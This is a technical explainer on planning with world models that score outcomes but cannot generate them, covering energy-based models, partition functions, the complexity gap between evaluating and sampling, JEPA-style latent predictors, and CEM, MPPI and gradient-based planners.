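# Planning with world models that can score outcomes but cannot generate them

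## What it means to score outcomes without generating them

A world model is a learned model of what follows from an action in a given situation. Yann LeCun summarizes this as "state, action, next state" in *Learning Abstractions* (2026), his published conversation with Manyika. A robot can use a world model to try out a movement before making it. An engineer can also use one to search for actions that lead to a desired end state.

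Given a state and an action, many world models generate the next video frame or a whole imagined episode. A score-only model instead takes an outcome that somebody supplies and returns a score for how plausible or how good it is. The scores may be excellent, but nobody has an efficient way to produce outcomes in the proportions they imply. This makes planning, exploring and checking for safety harder, because the usual method for each is to run a model forward many times and count what happens.

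Most of the theory concerns energies. An energy E(x) is a score for which lower is better, and it fixes probabilities by the rule

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

where Z, the partition function, is the sum or integral of exp(−E) over every possible outcome. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, a tutorial that recasts much of the field in these terms, describe Z as often unknown and intractable to compute. Without it, exp(−E(x)) is only an unnormalised weight. The ratio of two weights from the same distribution is a ratio of probabilities, since Z cancels, but a single weight has no meaning alone. (Writers on diffusion models also use "score" for the gradient of a log density. That is a different object and needs its longer name.)

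An evaluator takes an outcome and returns its probability. A generator takes random bits and returns an outcome, and over many runs the frequency of each outcome matches its probability. A language model does both because it builds the probability of a text from next-word probabilities, which it can normalise over a finite vocabulary. The image generators known as GANs turn noise into pictures but don't assign them a probability density. An energy function without its normalising constant Z does neither, since it gives only relative probabilities and doesn't produce samples. Dai and Du present this as a tradeoff in which many distributions are simpler to write as energies than as a chain of easy steps, but inference takes much more computation.

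### A courier with two routes

Suppose a courier company has a model that gives an unnormalised weight to each combination of route and outcome.

| Route | Outcome | Weight | Energy | Probability, given the route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | on time | 40 | −3.69 | 40% |
| Shortcut | late | 40 | −3.69 | 40% |
| Shortcut | collision | 20 | −3.00 | 20% |
| Main road | on time | 9 | −2.20 | 90% |
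| Main road | late | 1 | 0.00 | 10% |
| Main road | collision | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.1% |

"Shortcut, on time" and "shortcut, late" tie for the highest weight. A planner that looks for the best-scoring punctual delivery will therefore choose the shortcut. Even a collision on the shortcut outscores a punctual trip by the main road, 20 to 9. But the last column, which divides each weight by the total for its route (100 for the shortcut and 10.01 for the main road), favors the main road. Trips by the main road are on time in 90% of cases, compared with 40% for the shortcut, and end in a collision in 0.1% of cases, compared with 20%.

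The trouble lies in a constant. What a planner needs is the conditional distribution

p(s′ | s, a) = exp(−E(s, a, s′)) / Z(s, a)

in which s is the present state, a the action, s′ the next state, and Z(s, a) a separate partition function for every state and action. Anyone may add to the energy a quantity that depends on s and a alone, and no conditional probability moves. Multiply the three main-road weights by 1,000, for instance: the last column stays as it was, and the main road now has the best raw score in the table. A ranking that flips under a change with no effect on the predictions cannot be a ranking of actions.

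Sometimes the constant reflects something the planner doesn't want, such as how popular a route was. If the company fitted its model to a logbook in which couriers took the shortcut ten times as often, the weights would describe the joint distribution of routes and outcomes, and "shortcut, on time" would score well partly because the shortcut was popular. Dai and Du stress that one energy function can represent either the joint or the conditional distribution, depending on which partition function normalizes it. Within a single route, the planner can compare the raw weights without knowing Z. On the shortcut, for example, a collision is half as likely as an on-time arrival.

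The division is quick with three outcomes per route, but the courier example stands in for models where nobody can do it. The survey *World Models* (2026) gives a colour frame of 256 by 256 pixels as 196,608 dimensions. For an energy over such frames, Z(s, a) covers every possible frame, and the planner needs a new Z for each action it considers.

### Four cases that look alike

Four kinds of model attract the description "it can judge but not generate", and they lack different things.

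The simplest model of this kind is an energy function over state, action and next state, with no generator attached. *Cognitively Inspired Energy-Based World Models* (Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues, 2024) presents a close relative, a network that takes a context and a candidate next state and returns one number for how well they fit. To make a prediction, it starts from a random candidate and follows the gradient of the energy until the energy settles. The paper argues for this design with the example of a vehicle approaching a fork in the road. An energy model can represent both outcomes by giving each a low energy, whereas a model that outputs a single next frame has to pick one. But the refinement only produces a low-energy state, and nothing guarantees that repeated runs will end left and right in the proportions the energy implies. The model therefore still lacks the normalizing constant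 Z(s, a) and a procedure for sampling next states in those proportions.

A latent predictor with a cost looks similar but has a different limitation. The best-known family is LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) describes an encoder that turns the context x and the target y into representations, and a predictor that estimates the representation of y from that of x. Training reduces the distance between the estimate and the target representation. To plan, the system runs the predictor forward under a candidate sequence of actions and measures how far the end point is from the representation of a goal. The model therefore produces one abstract future per action sequence, but no observations that a person could look at and no distribution over possible futures.

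*Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) works out the consequences of the missing distribution. The engineer writes the distance function by hand after training, which mathematically amounts to assuming a Gaussian of fixed spread around the predicted point. A deterministic predictor trained on squared error learns the average future. When an action allows several futures, such as a courier arriving on time, arriving late or having a collision, the average may be a state that none of them passes through. In LeCun's original design, the predictor can take an extra latent variable to address this problem. Varying it yields a set of plausible futures, as Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) explains, but the set doesn't include how often each future occurs.

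Hu and colleagues close more of the gap by training the predictor to remove noise from the representation of the future. The training loss, evaluated at a goal, then bounds the negative log-likelihood of that goal given the actions, up to a constant that does not depend on the actions. Scores for different actions therefore share a zero point, which the courier's weights do not, though the bound is tight only if the learned model is exact. In a test environment where actions did not fully determine the future, their planner reached the goal in 86% of instances, compared with 38% for the hand-written distance. Their network can also generate samples, so it is not strictly score-only.

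The third case is a verifier beside a separate model that can propose. A verifier grades a complete answer or plan: unit tests for a program, say, or a learned reward model for a piece of advice. (A process verifier grades partial ones too.) LeCun describes the arrangement as "generate-and-select", with one component to produce candidates and another to rate them. The proposer is the reference model. If p(x) is its distribution, r(x) the verifier's reward and λ a temperature, the usual target is the tilted distribution

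p(x) · exp(r(x)/λ) / Z

where Z is now the average of exp(r/λ) over the reference model's own output. A high temperature leaves the reference model almost as it was, and a low one concentrates probability on whatever the verifier prefers. With a pass-or-fail verifier and λ near zero, the tilted distribution becomes the reference model conditioned on passing. Dai and Du point out that the temperature also limits how far anyone can exploit a faulty verifier, because it limits how far the target moves from the reference.

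Samples are plentiful here, but they follow the reference model's distribution, and the user wants samples from the tilted distribution. If the reference model almost never produces a good plan, the verifier will have few good plans to select.

Tilting is right for things the planner controls, such as the wording of an answer or a sequence of moves, but it misleads when applied to outcomes. Suppose a verifier fails collisions and passes everything else, and we tilt the shortcut's outcomes with λ near zero. In the tilted distribution, the shortcut is on time half the time, late half the time, and never has a collision. The real road is as dangerous as before, because tilting has only conditioned on avoiding a collision. The risk now appears in Z, each route's probability of avoiding a collision, which is 0.8 for the shortcut and 0.999 for the main road. Dai and Du warn more generally that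 when the dynamics are random, tilting whole trajectories by their reward also reweights what the world does toward favourable outcomes.

The last example is the Bayesian posterior, the distribution over hypotheses after seeing data. For a hypothesis h, it equals the prior probability of h times the probability of the data under h, divided by Z, the sum of this product over all hypotheses. The product is often easy to compute for any one hypothesis, but the sum seldom is. The uncertainty here is about which theory of the roads is true, whereas in the transition energy it is about what will happen on a given trip. Each theory may be easy to simulate once chosen, but the planner has no way to pick theories in proportion to their posterior probability, so it cannot average over them correctly.

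Yoshua Bengio's proposed Scientist AI is an example from the safety literature. *AI and World Models* (2026) describes it as a Bayesian world model with a related inference machine. Together they would act as a guardrail for another AI by answering questions about the consequences of the actions it recommends. Including an inference machine makes sense because few such questions can be answered from a posterior known only up to its normalizing constant Z without further inference.

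### Why build a model that cannot generate

Models that score outcomes with energies can be combined by adding those energies. Adding two energies multiplies the two distributions, so the low-energy outcomes of the sum are those that satisfy both, and neither partition function is needed. For example, a planner can take an energy for plausible robot trajectories, then add one that is low near the destination and one that is high inside each obstacle. This models the new task without training on it. Dai and Du explain that if a situation has K features with M possible values each, a single model must learn from enough of the M^K combinations, while separately trained parts need only KM conditional models. For ten features with five values each, that is 50 models instead of nearly ten million combinations. They reproduce a motion-planning example by Luo and colleagues, who trained a model on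 mazes with six obstacles. By adding the terms for separate groups of obstacles, the researchers could use it on mazes with more obstacles without retraining.

Adding energies gives the correct joint requirement only if the requirements are conditionally independent given the outcome and each energy is accurate in the region where the combination puts its probability. That region may contain few training examples for any one of the energies. Separately trained energies also have no common scale, so someone must choose the weights, and a collision term with too small a weight is outweighed by a punctuality term with a large one. Combining requirements with "or" is harder than with "and", because a mixture of two distributions in given proportions depends on the ratio of their partition functions, which is unknown. Constraints therefore compose well when all of them must hold, as safety requirements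 usually must.

The other reason to score outcomes without generating them is to avoid predicting unnecessary detail, as LeCun has argued for years. In *Learning Abstractions*, he starts from the success of language models. Nobody can say which word comes next, but there are finitely many words, so a model can assign a probability to each. For video, he says, a distribution over all possible frames is mathematically intractable, and "there are so many details that are just not in the input". In his view, cutting the frames into word-like tokens does not work that well either. LeCun (2025) lists as a fault of generative models that they "must predict every detail of the world". The 2022 Meta article gives the example of a driver who must anticipate the other cars but does not need to know the position of each leaf on the roadside trees.

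His remedy is to learn a representation that leaves out what no one can predict, and to make predictions within it. He regards this as ordinary scientific practice. The ideal gas law, for example, relates pressure to temperature and ignores the positions of individual molecules. AMI Labs is building a business on this approach. It states that generative approaches "do not work well" on unpredictable sensor data, and promises world models that plan "subject to safety guardrails". Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports a seed round of $1 billion for the company.

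The economy argument has some support beyond LeCun's own writing. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) reports experiments in which prediction in latent space held up when observations were unpredictable and planning was difficult. In the paper's theory, changing the number of latent dimensions trades approximation error against sample error, so leaving out information can reduce one while increasing the other.

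Defenders of generative models object more to discarding reconstruction than to the premise that exact pixels should not be the final goal. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) accepts that premise but would keep reconstruction, because its quality is a good way to trace what information a compressed representation has kept. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) adds that predicted pixels are easy to inspect, though they can take substantial computation, and that one should judge a model's representation separately from its capability, since a pixel model can support planning or verification. Generative models can also serve as simulators. In the approach that *LeWorldModel* (2026) contrasts with its own, an agent practises inside the generated world, and its policy then runs without a world model. Dai and Du describe a robot planner, UniPi, that generates a video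 of the task going well and then infers the actions between successive frames.

UniPi suggests that LeCun's intractability claim is too broad. Diffusion models can generate a usable video without computing a normalised probability for every possible video. Whether they generate different videos in the right proportions is a separate question, which matters a good deal for estimating risk. The objection that generation is wasteful is stronger, because a planner that uses capacity to predict details it will never need, such as leaves, has less left for predicting cars. The two approaches are also compatible. *Var-JEPA* (2026) derives a JEPA-like architecture from a probabilistic latent-variable model that reconstructs observations, with one training objective for both.

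For safety checks, the weak point of a non-generative model is that its encoder discards information. In Meta's account of JEPA, the encoder can drop information about the future that is hard to predict, which could include a child running into the road as well as the movement of leaves. Other terms in the training objective push the encoder to keep as much information as it can, but none of them separates harmless noise from rare danger. If the encoder drops something important, a cost computed on the representation cannot recover it, and the model produces no picture in which a person might notice that it is missing.

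## Working out which questions the model can answer

Before planning with a score-only model, an engineer needs to know which questions the model can answer. Most planning needs are covered by five queries: compare two outcomes, compute a gradient towards a better one, find the normalised probability of one outcome, find a conditional or marginal probability (how likely a collision is on the shortcut, whatever else happens), and draw a sample. Transition energies, latent predictors, verifiers and posteriors differ in which of these queries they support.

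| Query | Transition energy | Latent predictor with a cost | Verifier beside a reference model | Posterior known up to Z | Check on a small instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two outcomes | Yes, for the same state and action | As distances; a ratio of probabilities needs an assumed noise model | Yes, if the reference model also gives probabilities | Yes, from prior times likelihood | Compare each ratio with the exact one |
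| Take a gradient | Yes, for continuous outcomes | Yes, with respect to the actions | Seldom; text and pass-or-fail tests have none | Yes, for continuous parameters | Nudge each input and measure the change in score |
| Give a normalised probability | No | No | For the reference model at most | No | Add up all outcomes; the total must be 1 |
| Give a conditional or marginal probability | Only if few outcomes remain to add up | No | By counting samples, for events common under the reference model | Only if few hypotheses remain to add up | Add up the matching outcomes |
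| Draw a sample | No | One point, without frequencies | From the reference model, not from the tilted distribution | No | Compare frequencies over many draws with exact probabilities |

The last column relies on an instance small enough to list every outcome. Twenty yes-or-no variables give about a million outcomes, so a laptop can score them all, add up the weights to get Z, and compute the right answer to every query. On the courier's shortcut, the exact chance of arriving late when there is no collision is 40 out of 80, and a procedure that returns anything else is wrong. Measuring the main road's one-in-a-thousand collision rate to within about a tenth of its true value takes some 100,000 draws.

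Passing the test at this size shows that a procedure is correct, but not that it will run in a reasonable time on the real problem. Tewari (2025) points out in *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* that an evaluator and a generator are interchangeable given unlimited computation. Rejection sampling can generate outcomes using an evaluator, and a generator can be used to score an output by counting the share of random inputs that lead to it. With only a million outcomes, computation is effectively unlimited. So the engineer should repeat the test at 10, 15 and 20 variables and compare the running times. If the time doubles with each added variable, the procedure is just enumerating outcomes.

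The model's family is a rough initial guide to which questions it can answer. Like language models, normalizing flows (invertible networks that reshape simple noise) give both samples and densities, according to Tewari. Variational autoencoders give samples and a lower bound on the log density. Diffusion models give good samples, but recovering their density is typically intractable.

One useful exception to the conditional row is that an energy does give the probability of a single variable when all the others are fixed, because the sum covers only that variable's possible values. For a yes-or-no variable, that takes two evaluations. With 50 such variables left open, the sum has about 10^15 terms.

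### Why evaluating and generating come apart

The terms evaluator and generator come from *On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions* (Kearns, Mansour and colleagues, 1994), which defines both as circuits for a distribution over n-bit strings. Either is efficient if its size grows no faster than some polynomial in n.

Generating can be the easier job, because a generator may choose the hidden causes first and never has to work back to them from the result. *The Complexity of Distributions* has a tiny example, a string of random bits followed by its parity (1 if the number of ones is odd). Small circuits of fixed depth cannot compute parity. But take random bits x₁ to xₙ and output

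x₁, x₁+x₂, x₂+x₃, …, xₙ₋₁+xₙ, xₙ

with addition modulo 2. The first n outputs are uniformly random. In their sum everything cancels except xₙ, so the final bit is the correct parity, and yet no output depends on more than two inputs.

Kearns and colleagues proved a hardness result for circuits of OR gates, in which each output bit is 1 if any of its inputs is 1. Each gate has at most k inputs, and gates may share inputs. One generates a string by flipping a coin for each input and reading the gates' outputs. Computing the probability of a given string is #P-hard when k is 3 or more, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check.

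The proof encodes a counting problem in the circuit. For the formula "(x₁ or x₂) and (x₂ or x₃)", the circuit has one input for each variable and one switch for each possible pair of variables. Each pair has two outputs. One shows the switch, and the other is 1 if the switch or either variable is 1. The query is the probability that the switches for the formula's two pairs show 0, the third switch shows 1, and every other output is 1. The switches take these values with probability 1/8. When they do, the other outputs are all 1 exactly when the formula is true, which happens for 5 of the 8 assignments. The probability is therefore 5/64, and multiplying it by 64 gives the number of solutions to the formula.

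The same class is easy to learn if the learner only has to produce a generator. If a group of gates together have m distinct inputs, the probability that they all output 0 is 2^−m. The algorithm of Kearns and colleagues estimates such probabilities from samples to determine which gates share inputs, and for small k it reconstructs the circuit exactly.

A planner could still use a model that generates outcomes but cannot compute their probabilities, because it would have a simulator. A score-only model has the reverse limitation. Naor's *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation* (1996) gives a class of distributions that one can efficiently learn to evaluate but for which even an approximate generator is infeasible. In Tewari's account of the construction, anyone can compute the probability of any outcome from public information, but producing new valid outcomes requires inverting a cryptographic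 function, which is assumed to be infeasible to do efficiently without a secret key.

Digital signatures are one example. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. Let an outcome be a random n-bit message together with its signature, in a scheme where every message has exactly one valid signature. A pair then has probability 2^−n if the signature is valid and 0 otherwise. This evaluator is exact, and Z is known. A learner who has seen a thousand signed messages can repeat them, but without the secret key, it would have to forge a signature to generate a new one.

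*A computational phase transition for learning-to-sample from Ising models* (Risteski and Vuong, 2026) extends the signature example to a much more ordinary energy function, the Ising model. An Ising model has N spins, each +1 or −1. Its energy is the sum of a term for each interacting pair, with strengths given by a matrix J, and a term for each individual spin. If the largest and smallest eigenvalues of J differ by less than 1, efficient samplers exist. If they differ by any amount more than 1, Risteski and Vuong can build models in which the spins encode a signature checker. Their result assumes that the computational Diffie–Hellman problem, a standard basis for cryptography, is hard.

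In Risteski and Vuong's setting, the learner gets the exact parameters and a polynomial number of true samples, and still fails. With overwhelming probability, its output either matches the training data after a simple transformation or belongs to a set that has almost no probability under the true distribution. They call the first failure memorization and the second hallucination. Earlier methods can estimate the parameters of such models from data, so a team could fit the energy accurately and still be no closer to sampling from the model.

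### What one sample is worth

Logical formulas show the gap without any cryptography. Give weight 1 to each assignment that makes a formula true and weight 0 to the rest. Suppose the courier's depot has two rules: the van or the bike must go out, and the bike may go only if its battery is charged. With three yes-or-no variables there are eight combinations, and four obey both rules:

- the van alone, battery charged
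- the van alone, battery flat
- the bike alone, battery charged
- both vehicles, battery charged

So Z is 4 and each of these has probability 1/4. With 300 variables and a thousand rules, scoring a proposed assignment still takes one pass through the rules. But any sample would be a solution, so an efficient sampler would solve satisfiability, a standard example of a problem that complexity theorists believe has no efficient algorithm. Even a crude sampler would be enough. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event, so a sampler at distance one half from the target would still return a solution at least half the time. The gradient doesn't help, because the weight is flat wherever it is 0.

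Sampling solutions would be easy if we could count them. Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani showed in 1986 that approximate counting and approximate sampling are equally hard, up to polynomial factors, for self-reducible problems, in which fixing one variable leaves a smaller problem of the same kind. In the depot example, the van goes out in three of the four solutions, so the sampler sends it out with probability 3/4. The bike stays home in two of those three, so the sampler keeps it home with probability 2/3. The battery is charged in one of the remaining two solutions and flat in the other, so the sampler picks each with probability 1/2. The probability of ending at "van alone, battery charged" is therefore 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/4, which is correct for uniform sampling from four solutions.

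Counting from samples reverses the steps. Suppose the van is out in about 3/4 of many sampled solutions. In new samples with the van fixed as out, the bike stays at home in about 2/3. With that fixed too, the battery is charged in about half. Multiplying these fractions gives about 1/4 as the probability of the solution with the van out, the bike at home and the battery charged. That solution has weight 1, so Z must be about 4. Always fixing the more common value keeps each fraction at a half or above, where a modest number of samples can estimate it accurately. Sinclair and Jerrum later used a random walk over partial solutions to show that counts wrong by a constant factor are still good enough for sampling.

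Both directions need answers for every smaller problem along the way, as the signed messages show. Their total Z is 2^n, but once the message is fixed, the next step is to count the valid signatures that begin with 0. Answering such questions bit by bit amounts to forging the signature. Good estimates of Z for partly completed outcomes would therefore turn a scorer into a sampler, but a good estimate of the overall Z is not enough.

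### Models that write one piece at a time

An autoregressive model has the smaller sums built in, so each next-token probability in a language model already accounts for everything that might follow. Dai and Du describe training as fitting a network directly to the intractable sum over possible continuations, and they identify the drawback as losing the global energy.

Some distributions are hard for compact autoregressive models to represent. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) traces this limit to Lin and colleagues (2021), who studied autoregressive models with efficiently computable next-token probabilities. A compact energy-based model can represent strings that consist of a formula followed by an assignment that satisfies it, because it only has to check the assignment. In an autoregressive model, multiplying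 the next-token probabilities gives the probability that a string begins with a particular formula, and that probability is above zero exactly when the formula has a solution. A compact autoregressive model of these strings could therefore be used to decide whether a formula is satisfiable.

The argument assumes that NP is not contained in P/poly, meaning that no polynomial-size circuits solve satisfiability, even with a different circuit for each input length. More data and training don't help, because the number of parameters would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the string. Energy-based models avoid this limit, but they can't be sampled efficiently. Autoregressive models with hidden variables also avoid it, because they can choose a hidden assignment first and then generate a formula that the assignment satisfies. But they can't score strings efficiently, because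 scoring a string requires summing over all the hidden choices that could have produced it.

The order of writing can matter as much as the distribution. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) considers sentences that give a number and then its two prime factors. A program that composes the whole sentence before printing it can pick two random primes and multiply them. A model that writes from left to right must write the number first, with no record of the primes, and then factor it. If factoring is hard on average, any efficient autoregressive model has a total variation distance of at least 0.99 from the target once the strings are long enough.

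Such a sentence is easy to sample and easy to score up to a constant, by testing the factors for primality and multiplying them, so only the conditional query fails. A world model could likewise pass the tests in the first and last rows of the table and still be useless for working out what else is likely given an observation.

Arnon and colleagues show two ways around the obstacle. A model that can insert tokens anywhere can write the factors first and then put their product in front of them. Enough private memory also works. They prove that a model without memory can approximate one with k hidden bits of memory if its circuits are about 2^k times larger, so a bigger network could make up for the lack of ten hidden bits but might not be able to make up for the lack of a hundred.

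A model that can score strings could also generate them if it could compute the total probability of all strings that come before a given string in alphabetical order. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) uses this total. Strings with the same beginning are next to each other in that order, so subtracting two totals gives the probability of a beginning. Dividing the probability of a beginning extended by one token by the probability of the original beginning gives the probability of that next token. Neither an ordinary score nor an efficient sampler provides these totals. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert), some distributions have an efficient sampler and a perfectly efficient compression scheme, yet every efficient autoregressive model of them has an excess loss that grows at least in proportion to the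 string's length.

A planner makes a conditional query whenever it fixes a goal, because the goal specifies how the sequence must end. A language model readily continues a given beginning, but conditioning it on an ending is harder. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) examines systems that generate text or music under requirements such as rhyme, metre or a fixed ending. These systems often perform strikingly well, but they seldom condition the model exactly, so their samples are distorted relative to the true constrained distribution and may not cover all the valid solutions. A planner can tolerate this when any valid plan will do, but it is a serious flaw when the planner uses the share of samples with some feature to estimate a probability.

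### How much of this applies to a learned model

Satisfiability is hard in the worst case, and the other hard examples come from families designed to be hard. A learned energy for road traffic may well be easy to sample, since unlike a signature checker it was not designed to be hard.

A single mode is the best sign that sampling from the model will be practical. If the energy is convex, so that the density is log-concave, a walk that moves downhill with added noise covers the likely region in time polynomial in the number of dimensions, under mild smoothness conditions. Weak interactions also help, as the Ising threshold shows. Risteski and Vuong also cite work by Koehler and colleagues (2025) on Ising families in which learning to sample is easier than learning the energy's parameters.

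There is also reason for some optimism about energies trained against their own samples. Training raises the likelihood of the data by lowering the energy at real outcomes and raising it at outcomes drawn from the model, so the team must already have had some kind of sampler. It is less clear how far to trust that sampler. If it made only short runs from a standard starting point, training may have fitted the energy to those runs, so that they produce realistic outcomes even though the energy defines a quite different distribution. There may also be regions of very low energy that the sampler never visited. Enumerating a small version of the problem will expose both faults.

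Sampling is most likely to be hard where the score encodes exact checks, such as whether a program passes its tests or whether a schedule breaks any rule. Sums of separately trained energies may be hard to sample from for the same reason. Each depot rule is trivial to sample from on its own, but a satisfiability problem is just many such rules added together. Energies are attractive for planning mainly because they are easy to compose, but composing them can make sampling intractable. Lowering the temperature can do the same. Halving it doubles every entry of an Ising model's J, and therefore the eigenvalue gap, which can push a tractable model over the threshold. Posteriors become harder to sample from when several unrelated theories explain the data about equally well, because each theory is a separate mode.

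There is also a general reason for optimism. The training data came from the world, so if physical processes are no more powerful than efficient computation, an efficient process can generate such data. Xiao's *Learning to create is as hard as learning to appreciate* uses this argument to justify considering only distributions that an efficient process can sample.

The argument is only partly convincing. The source of the data may have information that the learner lacks, such as a secret signing key. A planner also usually needs outcomes that reach a goal, or rare ones that end in a collision, rather than outcomes in the proportions in which they occur in the world. As the factoring sentences show, conditioning can make an easy sampling problem hard.

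### Learning when somebody must generate the examples

Whether a distribution can be sampled efficiently also affects what a model can learn from it. PAC learning, the standard theory of learning from labelled examples, requires a learner to succeed under every distribution of examples, including those that no efficient process could produce. *Samplability Makes Learning Easier* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2026) requires success only under distributions with an efficient generator. It constructs a class of functions that takes exponentially many examples to learn in the standard setting but only polynomial time under this weaker requirement.

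The construction uses an evasive set, meaning one where an efficient generator can memorize and repeat some members but almost never produces any others. Every function in the class is 0 outside the set and arbitrary inside it. The learner stores the labels of the examples it has seen and answers 0 to everything else. It may be wrong about most of the set, but this adds almost nothing to its error because an efficient source of examples almost never produces those members.

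This first result needs no unproved assumption. For functions that are efficient to compute, Blanc and colleagues assume that one-way functions exist and conjecture that there are evasive sets whose members are easy to recognise. The conjecture would imply that P differs from NP, so a proof is probably far off.

Xiao showed that if labelling is hard to learn on samplable inputs, then learning to generate is hard in general, because a learner that could build a generator for labelled examples would make the labelling problem tractable. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, however, generating is easy to learn and labelling is hard for some particular classes.

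The evasive sets show that when a verifier is tested on generated cases, a high score applies only to inputs the test generator can reach. That is enough if the inputs in use come from an equally powerful source, but the margin can be small. For any generator size s, Blanc and colleagues construct a class that can be learned from polynomially many examples when a generator of that size supplies them, but needs exponentially many when the generator is larger by a factor of roughly n log s. The classes are artificial, but an attacker with a somewhat bigger budget than the testers could, in principle, find inputs about which the tested model has learned nothing.

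## Searching for actions with a good score

A planner often needs one good plan rather than a fair sample of plans. It can draw candidate actions from a distribution that is easy to sample, such as a Gaussian, and use the world model only to score them.

Usually, a plan is a sequence of actions a₁ to a_H, where H is the horizon, and the scorer is a latent predictor with a cost C, the distance between the predicted end state and the encoded goal image. All candidates have the same goal, so the planner can compare their costs directly. Most planners use one of three methods to search for the sequence with the lowest cost.

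### CEM, MPPI and gradient descent

The cross-entropy method (CEM) keeps a Gaussian over action sequences and narrows it round by round:

1. Draw N candidate sequences from the Gaussian.
2. Run the predictor through each one and compute its cost.
3. Keep the K cheapest candidates, the "elites".
4. Refit the Gaussian to the elites and go back to step 1.

For each number in the plan, the refit is

μ ← (1/K) Σ a⁽ⁱ⁾ and σ² ← (1/K) Σ (a⁽ⁱ⁾ − μ)²

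where both sums run over the elites. After the last round the planner returns μ.

*LeWorldModel* starts with mean 0 and variance 1, draws 300 candidates per round and keeps 30. It runs 30 rounds on Push-T, where the agent must push a T-shaped block into a target position, and 10 rounds on its other tasks. A plan covers 25 time steps, and each prediction advances five steps. On Push-T, a plan consists of 50 numbers, two per time step, and finding one takes 9,000 imagined runs, or 45,000 predictions. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) also draws 300 candidates per round and keeps 30, but runs 30 rounds on every task.

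Some versions of CEM, such as the one in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025), refit a full covariance matrix, which can capture correlations between actions, such as a left turn now and a right turn later. But 30 elites are too few to estimate the covariance of 50 numbers, because all later candidates would lie in a 29-dimensional slice of the 50-dimensional space. With these settings, fitting a separate variance for each number is safer.

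Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) also draws candidates around a current mean, but it replaces the cut-off between elites and the rest with smooth weights:

w_i = exp(−C_i/λ) / Σ_j exp(−C_j/λ) and μ ← Σ_i w_i a⁽ⁱ⁾

The temperature λ sets how strongly the weighting favors the best-scoring candidates. The denominator has the form of a partition function, but it is easy to compute because it sums over only the candidates. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (Destrade, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,000 perturbed candidates and a temperature of 0.005 to move an agent through a door in a wall, and 500 candidates and a temperature of 0.0025 in a maze.

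Gradient descent starts from one action sequence and changes every action a little in the direction that lowers the cost:

a_t ← a_t − η ∂C/∂a_t

Here η is the step size, and the derivative comes from backpropagation through the predictor, whose own parameters stay fixed.

Suppose the plan is a single number, the distance a cart should move, and its score is the squared distance from a mark at 3 metres, so lower is better. Four candidates move the cart by −1, 0, 1 and 2 metres and score 16, 9, 4 and 1. CEM with two elites keeps the last two and moves its mean to 1.5. MPPI with a temperature of 3 gives the candidates weights of about 0.005, 0.05, 0.25 and 0.69, which moves its mean to 1.64. Gradient descent starts at 0, where the slope is −6, and moves to 0.6 with a step size of 0.1.

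CEM's standard deviation is now 0.5, so the mark is three standard deviations away, and the spread will keep shrinking. If the score keeps improving in one direction and CEM selects the best tenth of candidates as elites, the mean of a one-number plan can move only about three starting standard deviations before the spread vanishes. If the starting Gaussian is too narrow, CEM may therefore converge on a plan that stops short of the goal.

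Suppose an obstacle lies straight ahead and the cart can pass it on the left or the right. If half the elites go left and half go right, their average goes straight into the obstacle. MPPI has the same problem because it also averages. Chance usually gives one side a majority, and later rounds increase it, but neither method can represent "left or right" with a single Gaussian. Gradient descent follows the slope from its starting point to one side and stays there, even if the other side is better. None of the three methods is guaranteed to find the best plan when the cost has several local minima.

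### What speaks for each planner

*DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) compared CEM and gradient descent on the same world model, which predicts the features that a pretrained image encoder assigns to each patch of a frame. Each planner made one plan and carried it out without correction. CEM reached the goal in 80% of maze trials and 86% of Push-T trials, while gradient descent reached it in 22% and 28%. Each task was tested on 50 pairs of starts and goals, so these gaps are too large to be due to chance.

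Gradients can fail when a task involves contact. Until the pusher touches the block, a small change to its path may not move the block, so the part of the cost that depends on the block is flat. With 300 candidates, there is a fair chance that a few of CEM's paths touch the block. In other tasks, the cost can be easy to descend. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) plots the cost of a single movement of a robot arm towards a target and finds it smooth and locally convex. The minimum is at about 5 cm, but the correct movement is 10 cm, so a perfect optimizer would move the arm in the right direction but only half the distance.

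The main argument for gradients is that they take less computation. One forward and one backward pass improve all 50 numbers of a Push-T plan at once, whereas CEM has to sample good combinations by chance. Doubling the horizon doubles the number of dimensions, and the share of random candidates near a good plan falls exponentially with that number. However, gradients need continuous actions and a differentiable scorer, so a planner with a pass-or-fail verifier has to use sampling.

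CEM suits a score with no natural scale because it uses only the ranking of the candidates, so multiplying every cost by ten leaves its plan unchanged. MPPI uses all its candidates, but its temperature has to match the scale of the cost. At the temperature of 0.005 used by Destrade and colleagues, a candidate whose cost is 0.05 higher than the best candidate's gets about 1/22,000 of the best candidate's weight.

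### Replanning

Prediction errors add up over the course of a plan, so later actions can be poor even when the first ones are good. Most systems therefore carry out only part of a plan, observe the new state, and search again, which is called model predictive control. V-JEPA 2-AC, the robot planning system in *V-JEPA 2*, executes one action before it replans.

In Zhou and colleagues' tests, replanning with CEM raised success from 80% to 98% in the maze and from 74% to 96% in a task with two rooms and a door. On Push-T, success rose from 86% to 90%, which is only two more successes in 50 trials. *LeWorldModel* and *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* both replan only after carrying out all 25 time steps of a plan. This saves computation, but an error in the second step goes uncorrected for the next 23.

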